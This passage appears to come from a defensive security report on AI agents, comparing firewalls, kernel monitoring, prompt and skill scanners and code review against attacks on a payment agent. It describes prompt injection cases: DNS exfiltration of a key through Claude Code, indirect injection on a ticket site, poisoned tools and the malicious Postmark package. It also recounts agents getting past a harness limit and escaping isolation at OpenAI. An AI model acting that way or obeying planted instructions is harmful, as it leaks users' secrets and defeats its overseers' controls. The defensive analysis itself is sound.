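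*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. Even if this is true, a filter that catches 80% of crude attempts still reduces the number that reach the agent, but the safety of a payment should not depend on it.

### Actions that never reach the gateway

Even a perfect filter can check only the traffic that passes through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) studies this limit separately from the quality of a firewall's decisions. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect and eight placements for a control, counting no control as one, and derives which paths each placement covers. Some results depend on how a company connects its systems, so the table counts only the paths that a placement always checks.

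| Placement | Paths always checked | Information available to the control |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | Complete tool requests |
| The same, with all direct outbound connections blocked | 1 | Complete tool requests |
| The same, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway | 3 | Complete tool requests |
| Inside the harness (three variants, one of them with a gateway as well) | 5 | Tool calls, in varying detail |
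| In the kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 | File names, network addresses and the history of each process |

The single path that a plain HTTP gateway always checks is an ordinary tool call over HTTP, such as the payment request above. Five paths escape every placement above the kernel:

- a tool that runs inside the harness writes a file or opens a connection by itself;
- the agent's code contacts a helper program on the same machine, which may pass the request on;
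- the agent hands a job to a scheduler, which runs it later;
- a process continues after the tool call that started it has ended;
- a tool server sends a request of its own back to the harness.

A second gateway would not help with these paths, because none of them passes through a gateway. Gore found an unexpected path of this kind while testing an agent whose harness could not install MCP servers. When told to install a malicious server, the agent searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there.

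Kernel monitoring covers far more paths but reveals little about what an action means. The kernel's record might show that the harness connected to the company's MCP server at 14:02, but not whether it read an invoice or paid a thief, or which task it was working on. The record also includes activity from every unrelated program on the machine.

Toyoda and colleagues tested part of this analysis. They replayed 15 fixed actions in two agent harnesses, without a model, and used a sensor in the kernel to record what happened. They compared this record with each control's log to see which actions the control had evaluated, which it had missed and which another mechanism had prevented. The 15 actions covered only four of the paths: tool calls over HTTP, calls to a local tool server, operations that a tool performs directly, and direct network connections. For those four, the results matched the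 predictions at every placement above the kernel. The predictions for the other eleven paths come from the analysis alone.

The kernel result was weaker than the table suggests. ActPlane, the only kernel-level product tested, evaluated seven of the 15 actions and missed all seven tool calls. The figure of 13 is therefore an upper limit, which a kernel-level product reaches only if its developers monitor every relevant operation.

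These counts also measure how many actions the control evaluated, not how many harmful ones it stopped. An action counts as checked whatever the control decided, so the fraudulent payment is included.

### A leak through the domain name system

In 2025 a security researcher found a way to steal files through Claude Code without opening a connection to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked the user to approve most shell commands but ran a list of supposedly safe ones without asking. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how the researcher asked Claude to examine the list, and Claude pointed out four commands that look up or contact other computers: `ping`, `nslookup`, `host` and `dig`.

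All four use the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. When a computer looks up the address of `invoices.example.com`, its query can pass through several servers before it reaches the one responsible for `example.com`. Whoever runs that server can read the full name. In the demonstration, an instruction planted in a source file led Claude Code to read a secret key, add it to the front of a domain name the researcher controlled, and run `ping` on the result, which sent the key to the researcher as part of the DNS query.

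The researcher reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic had fixed it by 6 June. The official record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), attributes the flaw to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that the agent did not need unrestricted arguments for every listed command at all times.

A gateway in front of the company's tool servers would have received nothing to inspect. A network rule that blocked web connections but still allowed DNS lookups would also have failed. To close this route, the company's own DNS server has to refuse lookups for names outside an approved list.

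### What firewalls do well

Firewalls are most useful for blocking requests that are wrong whatever the employee wanted, such as malformed requests and known exploits. Microsoft cites a flaw in MCP Inspector, a testing tool for MCP servers, that reportedly let attackers run code without logging in. The proper fix is to update the tool, but a firewall can block outside access to it until someone installs the update.

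Limits on rate and spending contain mistakes of every kind, including ones nobody anticipated. The company could combine three limits:

```
accept(payment) only if
      amount ≤ €5,000
  and total paid in the last 24 hours + amount ≤ €15,000
  and payments in the last hour < 20
```

The second line covers an agent that makes fifty smaller payments in a loop. As long as every payment passes through the gateway, no instruction can make the agent lose more than €15,000 in any 24 hours. Rate limits also protect the services themselves. Microsoft notes that MCP has no built-in way to stop an agent from repeatedly retrying a failing server, and these retries can bring down the systems behind it.

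A gateway can also keep a log that the agent doesn't write. Microsoft's toolkit records each attempted call, the decision and the outcome, and links the entries with hashes so that an investigator can detect later changes. The log includes refused calls, which may be the first sign that an agent is following planted instructions. It omits anything that bypassed the gateway, so an investigator should compare it with the logs of the services and the operating system.

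### Blocking destinations by default

A firewall can also apply a default-deny outbound rule to the agent's network, blocking every connection except those to an approved list of destinations. This can stop data theft more effectively than inspecting content, because a script can encrypt, split up or disguise the data so that a content filter doesn't recognize it. The outbound rule checks only the destination address, so disguising the data makes no difference.

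In experiments by Toyoda and colleagues, adding this rule to a gateway prevented both direct network connections in the workload, and the kernel's record confirmed this. The network had no open route for those connections, and the gateway never evaluated them.

The list takes some effort to get right. When Gore restricted Claude Code's network access, the agent could not connect until the list included addresses belonging to Datadog, a monitoring company, as well as Anthropic's own. The restriction did not work with Codex at all, because it conflicted with Codex's built-in network proxy.

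A more serious limit is that stolen data can leave through an approved destination. The accounts agent needs the mail service, which delivers to anyone. Isolation can also fail through shared systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which agents being evaluated internally at OpenAI, with some safeguards reduced, escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

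A company can also check what an agent sends to approved destinations. OpenAI's check in ChatGPT, called Safe Url, is meant to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. This is a narrower judgement than deciding whether incoming text is deceptive, because the check can examine both the information and its destination.

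### The six cases

The answers below assume an agent gateway with rules on tools and arguments, spending limits, and a default-deny outbound rule that also covers DNS.

| Case | Do firewalls stop it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deletes a supplier record | Yes | The gateway refuses any tool missing from its approved list. |
| 2. Pays the wrong account | No | The request is well formed, authenticated and within limits. A rule that compares the account with the supplier records would stop it. |
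| 3. E-mails bank details outside the company | In part | A list of approved recipients would stop the message, but not one that sends the wrong details to an approved supplier. |
| 4. Acts by an unseen route | In part | The gateway receives nothing, but the outbound rule blocks the script's connection unless it goes through an approved service. |
| 5. A tool changes after approval | In part | The gateway can flag a suspicious new description. A hidden recipient added inside the e-mail tool does not appear in the agent's request. |
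| 6. Renews a subscription | No | The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit. |

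## Linting prompts, tool descriptions and skills

Prompt linting checks the text that will shape an agent's requests, before an API firewall checks the requests themselves. The term has no standard definition. Some tools called prompt linters mostly check how clearly a prompt is written, while others, usually called scanners, search tool descriptions and skills for malicious instructions. Both kinds work in much the same way.

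### How a linter works

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, describe a range of tools for checking skills. The steps below combine features of these and similar tools, and any one product may leave some out:

1. The linter collects the text. For a system prompt, this means reading a file. For an MCP server, it requests the list of tools, just as a harness would. For a skill, it reads SKILL.md and the scripts that come with it.
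2. It compares the text with patterns typical of attacks, such as commands to disregard other instructions or to collect credentials.
3. It searches for secrets, such as API keys, and for characters that a person reading the file would not see.
4. It compares the permissions and purpose that a skill declares with what its instructions and scripts ask for. A skill that claims to format invoices has no obvious reason to send e-mail.
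5. It may ask a language model for a verdict on the whole text.
6. It blocks the text or issues a warning, depending on how serious the findings are and where the company has set the threshold.

Suppose the accounts agent has this system prompt:

```
1  You are the accounts agent. Pay supplier invoices promptly.
2  Pay only approved invoices.
3  Ask a manager before paying more than €5,000.
4  Finish every task without asking questions.
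5  If the bank details look wrong, use your judgement.
6  Payment service key: (a working 32-character key)
7  At month end, follow the rules at https://finance-notes.example
```

A linter with all six steps could report the following:

| Line | Finding | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | One line requires a question and the other forbids questions. | Warn |
| 5 | "Look wrong" and "use your judgement" set no test the agent can apply. | Warn |
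| 6 | The prompt contains a working key. | Block |
| 7 | The prompt relies on an outside page, which can change after the check. | Warn |

The key in line 6 is the most valuable finding. The harness attaches credentials to requests, so the model doesn't need the key, and a planted instruction could lead the model to repeat it to an attacker.

The prompt has no line restricting payments to the account on file, the rule that matters in case 2, and the linter does not report the omission. A general-purpose linter cannot determine that the company needs this rule, but the company could add its own check that rejects any accounts prompt without it.

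Linters produce many warnings about style on real prompts, but few useful ones about security. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, ran PromptLint, a rule-based linter, on 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed. It found overlong sentences in 95% of the prompts, vague quantifiers in 87% and inconsistent terminology in 81%. Its rule for secrets flagged four prompts, but none contained a credential. The flagged text was instructions for handling tokens and environment variables. PromptLint also gave low security scores to prompts that quoted attacks to warn the model about them.

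In a separate check, the researchers found 85 prompts that told the model both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them, much like lines 3 and 4 above. Some of these instructions may not conflict, because they may apply to different situations. Patsakis and colleagues conclude that linting is a natural way to find contradictions and outdated references, but that their results do not support using it as a security check.

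### Text that arrives after the check

The accounts agent can still pay a thief even if a linter has approved its system prompt, tool descriptions and skills. In case 2, the forged note arrives with the invoice, perhaps months after the company ran the linter. Only a filter that works during the run, like those in the previous section, can examine the note.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 agent test sessions, some with attacks and some without, in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. In 51% of them, the agent used no MCP server, so a scanner for tool descriptions would have had nothing to check. The attacks in those sessions came through files, web pages, the user's own request, saved memory or retrieved documents. The researchers chose the mix of sessions, so the figure does not show how often real attacks take each route.

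A company can move some of this text into files that a linter can check. For example, it could copy the month-end rules into a skill and remove their web address from line 7 of the prompt. The finance team would then have to submit each new version of the rules for checking, but nobody could change the agent's instructions just by editing a web page.

### Harmful instructions in ordinary words

A linter may miss harmful text even when the text is there to check. Legitimate tool descriptions and skills often tell an agent to run commands, install programs or use credentials. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, argue that malice usually lies in the relationship between what a skill asks for and what it claims to do. For example, a request for an access token is reasonable in a skill that connects to the payment service and suspicious in one that converts currencies, but a rule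 that looks for the word "token" treats both the same way.

In September 2026, King and colleagues tested one rule-based scanner on this problem. They made 82 malicious modifications to real MCP servers and let an agent use the servers in isolated containers. They then ran Cisco's mcp-scanner on the tool list from each session, using only the scanner's built-in offline rules. The scanner flagged 116 of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect (15.9% recall) and 16.3% of the other 1,140 sessions.

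No scanner that reads only tool lists could have detected 52 of the 82 modifications, because they changed what the server did and left the tool list unchanged. The other 30 altered the descriptions, but this scanner's rules match particular phrases, and the altered descriptions contained the same kind of demand in different words.

A false-positive rate of 16.3% has worse consequences than it may seem to, because most servers are sound. Suppose a company scans 1,000 servers, of which 10 have been tampered with:

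```
tampered servers flagged:    10 × 0.159  ≈    2
sound servers flagged:      990 × 0.163  ≈  161
correct warnings:             2 / 163    ≈   1%
```

The company would have to investigate about 163 warnings to find two tampered servers, and it would miss the other eight. About 1.2% of the flagged servers would be tampered with, compared with 1% of all servers, so picking 163 servers at random would work about as well.

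This calculation probably overstates the false alarms. The rates apply to sessions rather than servers, and some of the 1,140 sessions used a tampered server whose attack never took effect. A warning about such a server would be correct but counts as a false alarm. The researchers did not test the scanner's option to consult a language model. Most of them work at Amazon Web Services, and their paper uses attacks they wrote themselves to argue for monitoring the operating system instead.

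### Scanners that consult a model

A language model can compare a skill's instructions with its stated purpose, so it ought to do better than fixed rules. Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. They generated most of the malicious skills with a model and kept only those that carried out the intended attack in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs. The table shows four of the configurations:

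| Scanner | Attacks in code caught | Attacks in instructions caught | All malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Cisco, with GPT-5.4-mini | 96.5% | 83.1% | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent), with GPT-5.4-mini | 99.2% | 74.8% | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Sentry, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.8% | 97.6% | 98.4% | 23.4% |

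The models greatly increase the number of attacks caught, but all three model-assisted scanners flag more benign skills than Cisco's rules do. Attacks in instructions are harder to catch than attacks in code for every scanner in the table. Two of the model-assisted scanners did worst on skills that slip biased or false content into the agent's answers. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of these and Cisco with a model caught 32.1%.

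The figures may overstate how well the scanners detect attacks in instructions. These attacks leave little trace in the operating system, so the researchers used another language model to confirm that each one had worked. An attack too subtle for that model to notice would not have entered the benchmark.

Sentry's results are still far more useful than mcp-scanner's. Guo and colleagues cite the security company Snyk, which confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on the ClawHub marketplace, or about 19 per 1,000. At that rate, Sentry would flag nearly all 19 malicious skills in every 1,000, along with about 230 benign ones. Only one warning in 13 would be correct, but a company using Sentry could focus its review on about 250 skills instead of 1,000 and would miss very few attacks.

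In another benchmark, Truong-Le and colleagues tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills and found less benefit from adding a model. They also built a pipeline in which an agent tries out each skill in a sandbox, skipping dangerous steps and recording what the skill instructed it to do. Other models then assess this record along with the skill's text and pattern-matching results.

| Configuration | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) |
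|---|---|---|
| Cisco, rules only | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco, with Qwen3 8B | 68 | 40 |
| Pipeline, skill text only | 54 | 21 |
| Pipeline, text and pattern matches | 28 | 3 |
| Pipeline, text and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| Full pipeline | 68 | 5 |

Adding Qwen3 8B, a small open model, made Cisco's scanner worse on both counts. The pipeline used a much larger model, Qwen3.5 122B, to plan the investigation and reach the verdict, so its lead over Cisco's scanner may come from the model as much as from the design. The four pipeline rows share the same models, so comparing them is fairer. Adding the sandbox record to the text let the pipeline catch nine more malicious skills and flag 16 fewer benign ones. Recording what a skill tries to do therefore seems to help more than reading its text again.

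The researchers allowed up to five minutes for each sandbox run, and the reasoning stage took a median of more than five minutes per skill in its slowest configuration. That delay is acceptable before installing a skill but not each time an agent loads one. A single sandbox run may also fail to reach the harmful part of a skill, so a clean result does not prove that the skill is safe.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

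Cisco's rules caught 91% of malicious skills in the benchmark of Truong-Le and colleagues but 36% in that of Guo and colleagues. In a third benchmark, *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), Cisco's scanner missed nearly all the malicious skills from held-out sources. Different alert thresholds probably explain part of the gap. Truong-Le and colleagues treated a skill as malicious if Cisco's rules produced any alert, whereas the main setting in *MaliciousSkillBench* required a high-severity alert. Lowering that threshold caught more attacks but caused more false alarms, and no setting did well on both measures.

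A scanner's measured recall also depends on which skills it is tested on. Of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from public sources, 86% used the same basic trick of requiring a fake program as a prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81% of them. VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus engines, caught only 21.6% of the full benchmark, but its recall was 66 percentage points higher on this narrow public sample. Testing on the public sample alone would make it look like one of the best tools available.

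Developers' tests of their own scanners deserve particular caution. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) introduces the scanner SkillFortify and reports that it caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 benign ones. The benign skills were generated to contain no malicious behaviour. In *MaliciousSkillBench*'s test on other people's skills, SkillFortify had a much higher false-positive rate than the two scanners tested alongside it.

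Scanners also disagree about the skills that people install. In *Context Matters* (2026), a study of skill marketplaces, a classifier based on GPT 5.3 failed 38.8% of the skills in one collection, while Cisco's scanner failed 16.7%. The skills had no verified labels, so neither figure shows how many were malicious. A company choosing a scanner should therefore run it on skills it already trusts, to count false alarms, and on known malicious skills from several sources.

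### Rules the model may not follow

A linter can confirm that line 2 of the accounts agent's prompt contains "Pay only approved invoices", but not that the model will obey it. Many vendors rely on such rules. Patsakis and colleagues found written defences against prompt injection in the sampled prompts of 35 of the 62 vendors. Most of these vendors only told the model not to reveal its instructions, and the researchers note that they collected mainly leaked prompts.

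Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tested how well prompt rules work. They built a ticket website with an AI assistant that could fetch any web address, including an administrative service that outsiders could not reach. In four direct attacks, the attacker used the chat to make the assistant probe the machine for running services, reveal user records, change data, or trigger an action that returned no visible result. In an indirect attack, the attacker planted an instruction in an event review, and the assistant read it when an ordinary user asked about the event.

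One version of the system prompt placed no limits on the addresses. The other listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. The researchers made ten attempts for each combination of attack and model that they tested. With the rules in place, none of the four direct attacks succeeded on any of the seven models. The table shows the remaining results:

| Model | Direct attacks without rules (successes in 40) | Indirect attack without rules (successes in 10) | Indirect attack with rules (successes in 10) |
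|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same rules stopped every attempt at the indirect attack on GPT-oss but none on Llama. Ten attempts in a single conversation are too few to show that the rules made Llama more vulnerable, but they show that a clear list of permitted addresses was not enough to protect it. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack even without the rules. If a company changes its agent's model, the same prompt may therefore give more or less protection, and a linter would not detect the difference.

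The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers tried only one planted instruction and did not refine it. A determined attacker would refine it against the models that resisted.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend enforcing such limits in ordinary application code. The assistant would supply only an event number, and the application would check it and build the address. For the accounts agent, the €5,000 limit in line 3 belongs in the gateway or the payment service. It should also appear in the prompt so that the agent will ask a manager.

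According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, security specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, similarly advise companies with confidential data to apply the user's permissions when the agent retrieves data, so that forbidden records never reach the model. They warn that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden." Amazon sells security services of this kind, but the failure with Llama supports the warning.

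### When an approved tool changes

Tool descriptions were already a known target in 2025, when the security company Invariant Labs published a notice about "tool poisoning". King and colleagues cite it among several working demonstrations of attacks through agents' tools. A linter might catch a poisoned description during the first review, but in case 5 the tool is harmless then and changes later.

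Pinning addresses part of this problem. The company records a hash of each approved tool, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text it was computed from. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes combining the fingerprints of all an agent's tools and storing the result in the agent's digital certificate. In simplified form:

```
H      =  SHA-256(name, version, content hash and
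                  permissions of every tool, in a fixed order)
allow access only if  H(now) = H(approved)
```

If a server adds a tool, rewords a description or asks for a new permission, the values no longer match and the agent loses access until a person approves the change. New messages and invoices don't affect the match because they aren't part of the tool list. In the simpler of Zhou's two designs, verification takes about 97 microseconds, so the harness can repeat it whenever it receives a tool list. Requiring approval would reverse the usual practice that Errico and colleagues describe, in which harnesses give agents new tools immediately.

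What pinning detects depends on what the content hash covers. For an open-source tool, Zhou hashes the source code. The autumn update that adds a hidden recipient to every e-mail would then change the hash, and the agent could not use the updated tool until someone reviewed the code. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, which includes the name, the version and the format of requests. If the supplier adds the hidden recipient on its own server without changing that description, the hash stays the same. Hashing the description would also miss the 52 modifications in the mcp-scanner test that left the tool list unchanged.

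Any update changes the fingerprint, whether or not it is harmful, so somebody has to review each update, and most are probably routine. A company can reduce the work by running the linter on the new version and showing the reviewer only the differences, with new permissions and new outside addresses at the top. If reviewers approve every update without reading it, pinning only delays an attack.

The company's own prompts need linting too. Patsakis and colleagues compared successive system prompts that Anthropic had published for two of its model families and found that each release added or removed about 1,300 to 1,400 words on average. With changes that large, a clean result for one version is little evidence that the next is clean, so the linter should run after every edit.

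### The six cases

These answers assume that the company lints its system prompt, tool descriptions and skills, and pins every approved tool.

| Case | Does linting stop it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deletes a supplier record | In part | A linter can flag a deletion tool the agent does not need. If the tool stays, a rule against deleting records may not hold. |
| 2. Pays the wrong account | No | The forged note arrives with the invoice, after the check. |
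| 3. E-mails bank details outside the company | In part | A linter may catch a skill or tool description that asks for this, but not an instruction in an invoice. |
| 4. Acts by an unseen route | In part | A linter may flag a skill that tells the agent to contact an unknown address. It never reads a script that the agent writes during the run. |
| 5. A tool changes after approval | In part | Pinning stops a changed description, or changed code if the hash covers it. A hidden change on the supplier's server passes. |
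| 6. Renews a subscription | No | A linter can confirm that the prompt forbids new commitments, but not that the model will obey. |

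## Reviewing the agent's code and the code it writes

Linters check the text that steers the accounts agent, while code review is designed for programs such as the harness, the tools and the MCP server. Reviewers now also have to check code that agents write. Developers often have coding agents write these programs, and the accounts agent may write its own script during a run.

### What review can establish about the agent's own code

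Suppose a developer submits this payment tool for the company's MCP server:

```
1  BANK_KEY = "(a working key)"
2
3  @server.tool
4  def create_payment(invoice, payee, account, amount):
5      row = db.query("SELECT status FROM invoices WHERE id = '" + invoice + "'")
6      if row.status == "approved":
7          bank.pay(payee, account, amount, BANK_KEY)
8
9  server.run(address="0.0.0.0", require_login=False)
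```

A competent reviewer would find four defects, all of them familiar from conventional software:

| Lines | Defect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exposed secret | Anyone who can read the source code can use the bank key. |
| 4–7 | Missing permission check | The tool never looks for `payments.create` in the caller's token, so an agent with permission only to read invoices can pay them. |
| 5 | Injection flaw | The invoice number goes straight into a database query, so a caller can rewrite the query. |
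| 9 | Unsafe default | The server accepts connections from any network it is attached to, without a login. |

Static analyzers can find some of these flaws automatically. To find the injection flaw, an analyzer works out which functions call which, marks where untrusted data enters (sources) and which operations could do damage (sinks), and reports any path from a source to a sink that has no check on it. In an ordinary web application, the sources are mostly form fields and web addresses. In an MCP server, every tool argument is a source, because the model generates it and may have processed text planted by an attacker first.

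A reviewer who knows the company's payment rules should also object to line 4. The tool accepts the payee, the account and the amount as arguments, so the model's output determines where the money goes. If the developer removes those three arguments, the tool can take the amount from the approved invoice and the account from the supplier records. The agent then couldn't send the fraudulent payment in case 2, because a request would have no field for the attacker's account number. The agent could still name the wrong invoice. Changes like this are probably the most useful result of reviewing an agent's code, since they move a decision from the model to a program that people can inspect.

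### The order of the steps is not in the code

Reviewers can learn what each tool does when the agent calls it, but not which tools it will call. If the agent has 20 tools and takes ten steps, the number of possible sequences is:

```
20^10 = 10,240,000,000,000 ≈ 10^13
```

A computer checking a million sequences a second would need almost four months to get through them all. The count also excludes the arguments, and many runs are much longer than ten steps.

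A large number of paths does not by itself defeat static analysis. An ordinary program with 44 independent yes-or-no branches has more than 10^13 paths, and analyzers cope because the code states the condition for each branch, which lets them rule out whole groups of paths at once. The central loop of a harness has no such conditions:

```
repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply is a message to the user: stop
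    context = context + run(reply.tool, reply.arguments)
```

An agent can call its tools in any order. Which one it calls next depends on the model's weights and whatever is in the context, so the source code alone doesn't determine what the agent will do. A reviewer can still confirm that the loop runs only registered tools and logs every call. A rule about payments has to be enforced inside the payment tool, or at a checkpoint in front of it, so that it applies whatever the agent did earlier.

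### Attacks written as instructions

Skills can combine code with written instructions, but code analyzers read only the code. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) compared three standard analyzers with SkillScan, the paper's own scanner for skills, which also uses a language model. The three were Bandit, which checks Python code; Semgrep, which matches patterns in many languages; and Snyk Code, a commercial product. The test set contained 50 vulnerable and 50 benign skills.

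| Tool | Vulnerable skills found | Instruction-level attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 58% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 64% | 0% |
| Snyk Code | 68% | 0% |
| SkillScan | 82% | 78.6% |

The percentages in the middle column deserve little weight because the paper contradicts itself. According to another appendix, which mentions only an informal trial on 50 skills, the researchers did not benchmark SkillScan against these tools. The reported precision, the share of warnings that were correct, is also hard to reconcile with that sample. Bandit's 58% would be 29 of the 50 skills. With 29 correct warnings, precision would be 93.5% if there were two false alarms and 90.6% if there were three, but the paper reports 91.2%.

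The findings of zero detections are more credible. The informal trial also found that Bandit detected no prompt injection, which is expected because these analyzers do not interpret the instructions in SKILL.md. A skill could tell the agent to summarise the user's login keys in its reply without containing any suspicious code.

Most skills have no code to analyze. Of the 31,132 that Liu and colleagues collected from two marketplaces, 11.5% included scripts. The odds of SkillScan flagging a skill were about twice as high for skills with scripts, so the code is still worth reading.

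People can review both parts, but the work is slow and reviewers sometimes disagree. Two security researchers labelled 200 of the skills, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each, and at first they disagreed about 34 of them. At that pace, a company installing 50 skills would need 12.5 to 25 hours of an expert's time, and twice that for a second opinion.

### Flaws that appear only when tools are chained

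Reviewers can also miss a flaw even after reading every line of every tool. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, November 2026) gives the example of an MCP server with two tools. One runs shell commands but blocks any that contain a forbidden word, such as the command for deleting files. The other writes text to a file. An attacker can have the agent use the second tool to write the forbidden command into a file, then use the first to run that file. The command that runs the file contains no forbidden word, so the first tool runs it.

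Neither tool's code calls the other's. An analyzer that follows function calls finds no connection between them, because the connection exists only once a model or a user invokes them in that order. Zha and colleagues built an analyzer, SCAN-MCP, that looks for such connections:

1. It finds the code behind each tool and collects the functions that code calls.
2. A language model lists the sources and sinks in each tool.
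3. For every ordered pair of tools, the model judges whether the first could supply something the second uses, such as a file or a database record, or could make the second possible.
4. Conventional code assembles chains of up to four tools that start with untrusted input and end in a dangerous operation.
5. The model drafts an attack for each remaining candidate, and for a sample of them an analyst tries it out in an isolated virtual machine.

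Working with pairs of tools makes the problem manageable. Twenty tools form 380 ordered pairs. Even if every pair were connected, there would be 123,500 chains of two to four different tools instead of 10^13 sequences.

The researchers ran SCAN-MCP and four alternatives on 100 servers and tried to reproduce every flaw that any of the five reported. "Model alone" means the language model that SCAN-MCP used for its main reasoning, reading the source code without SCAN-MCP's other steps.

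| Analyzer | Single-tool flaws confirmed | Tool-chain flaws confirmed | Share of all reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 27 of 141 | none reported | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 70 of 191 | none reported | 37% |
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 0 of 2 | none reported | 0% |
| Model alone | 58 of 118 | 6 of 8 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | 105 of 130 | 19 of 20 | 83% |

To check that the 19 flaws depended on the chain, the researchers repeated each attack using only its last tool, with the same privileges and starting conditions. None of the 19 worked. In one of the chains they describe, the agent used a browser tool to open an attacker's page, click the page's file-selection button and upload a private file from the user's machine. The vendor first replied that this was outside the project's security scope, but about two weeks later it fixed how the tool handled file paths.

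The 19 confirmed flaws came from only nine of the 100 servers. SCAN-MCP missed 43 confirmed single-tool flaws that AI-Infra-Guard found and 44 that the model found on its own, so it makes sense to run more than one analyzer. When the researchers turned off SCAN-MCP's filters, they confirmed eight more tool-chain flaws but also got 69 reports that they could not confirm. Across the full collection of 10,121 servers, SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, 8,422 of them about chains. Nobody has tested most of these reports, so they should not be quoted as a count of vulnerabilities.

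On the accounts agent's server, an analyzer like this would probably report that the output of the invoice tool can flow into the e-mail tool, which is the route in case 3. The developers can't remove the connection, because the agent needs it to ask Harlow Print about an invoice, but they can narrow it, for instance by having the e-mail tool accept only addresses from the supplier records. If the two tools were on separate servers, SCAN-MCP would not find the route, since it analyzes one server at a time.

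### The Postmark package

A review covers only one version of a program, so it can miss malicious code added later, as happened with the unofficial Postmark server in case 5. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, someone copied the genuine server's code from Postmark's public repository and published it under the same name on npm, a registry from which developers install packages. The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every e-mail to the impostor's server.

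Postmark said it was not involved and had not published its server on npm at the time. A careful reviewer could therefore have read and approved the genuine code in Postmark's repository, then installed different code from npm. Reviewers need to check the package that will run.

Koi describes the tool as part of developers' daily routine, but the clean versions had very little time to earn developers' trust. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September, and puts total downloads at over 1,643. OSV, a public database of malicious packages, listed it on 26 September, nine days after the change (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). A company that refused any package version less than two weeks old would have avoided the malicious version.

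Anyone who compared version 1.0.16 with its predecessor would easily have spotted the new recipient on line 231. But many projects accept small updates automatically, so nobody makes the comparison. The company can prevent this by pinning packages as it pins tools, so that each new version waits for a review. After the discovery, the developer deleted the package from npm, but as Koi points out, this didn't remove it from machines that already had it. Those copies kept forwarding mail until somebody removed them.

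### How people review code written by agents

A developer at the company may ask a coding agent to repair the payment tool. The agent edits the files and opens a pull request, and someone is supposed to review the changes before they become part of the product.

In 2025, agents' code often went without human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked public GitHub projects over time and counted only pull requests that developers had merged, meaning accepted into the project. Among those from agents, the share merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for code written by people.

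It is less clear whether that review is independent. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. For security, it is safer to count the developer as the author, because the developer chose the task, wants it finished and may already have accepted the agent's account of what it did.

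The evidence on time is mixed as well. Agarwal and colleagues report that developers merged agents' pull requests several times faster than human ones and discussed them less, even per changed line. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merging, but the effect was small (−0.146), and it suggests that the agents' changes may simply be narrower and quicker to assess. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code.

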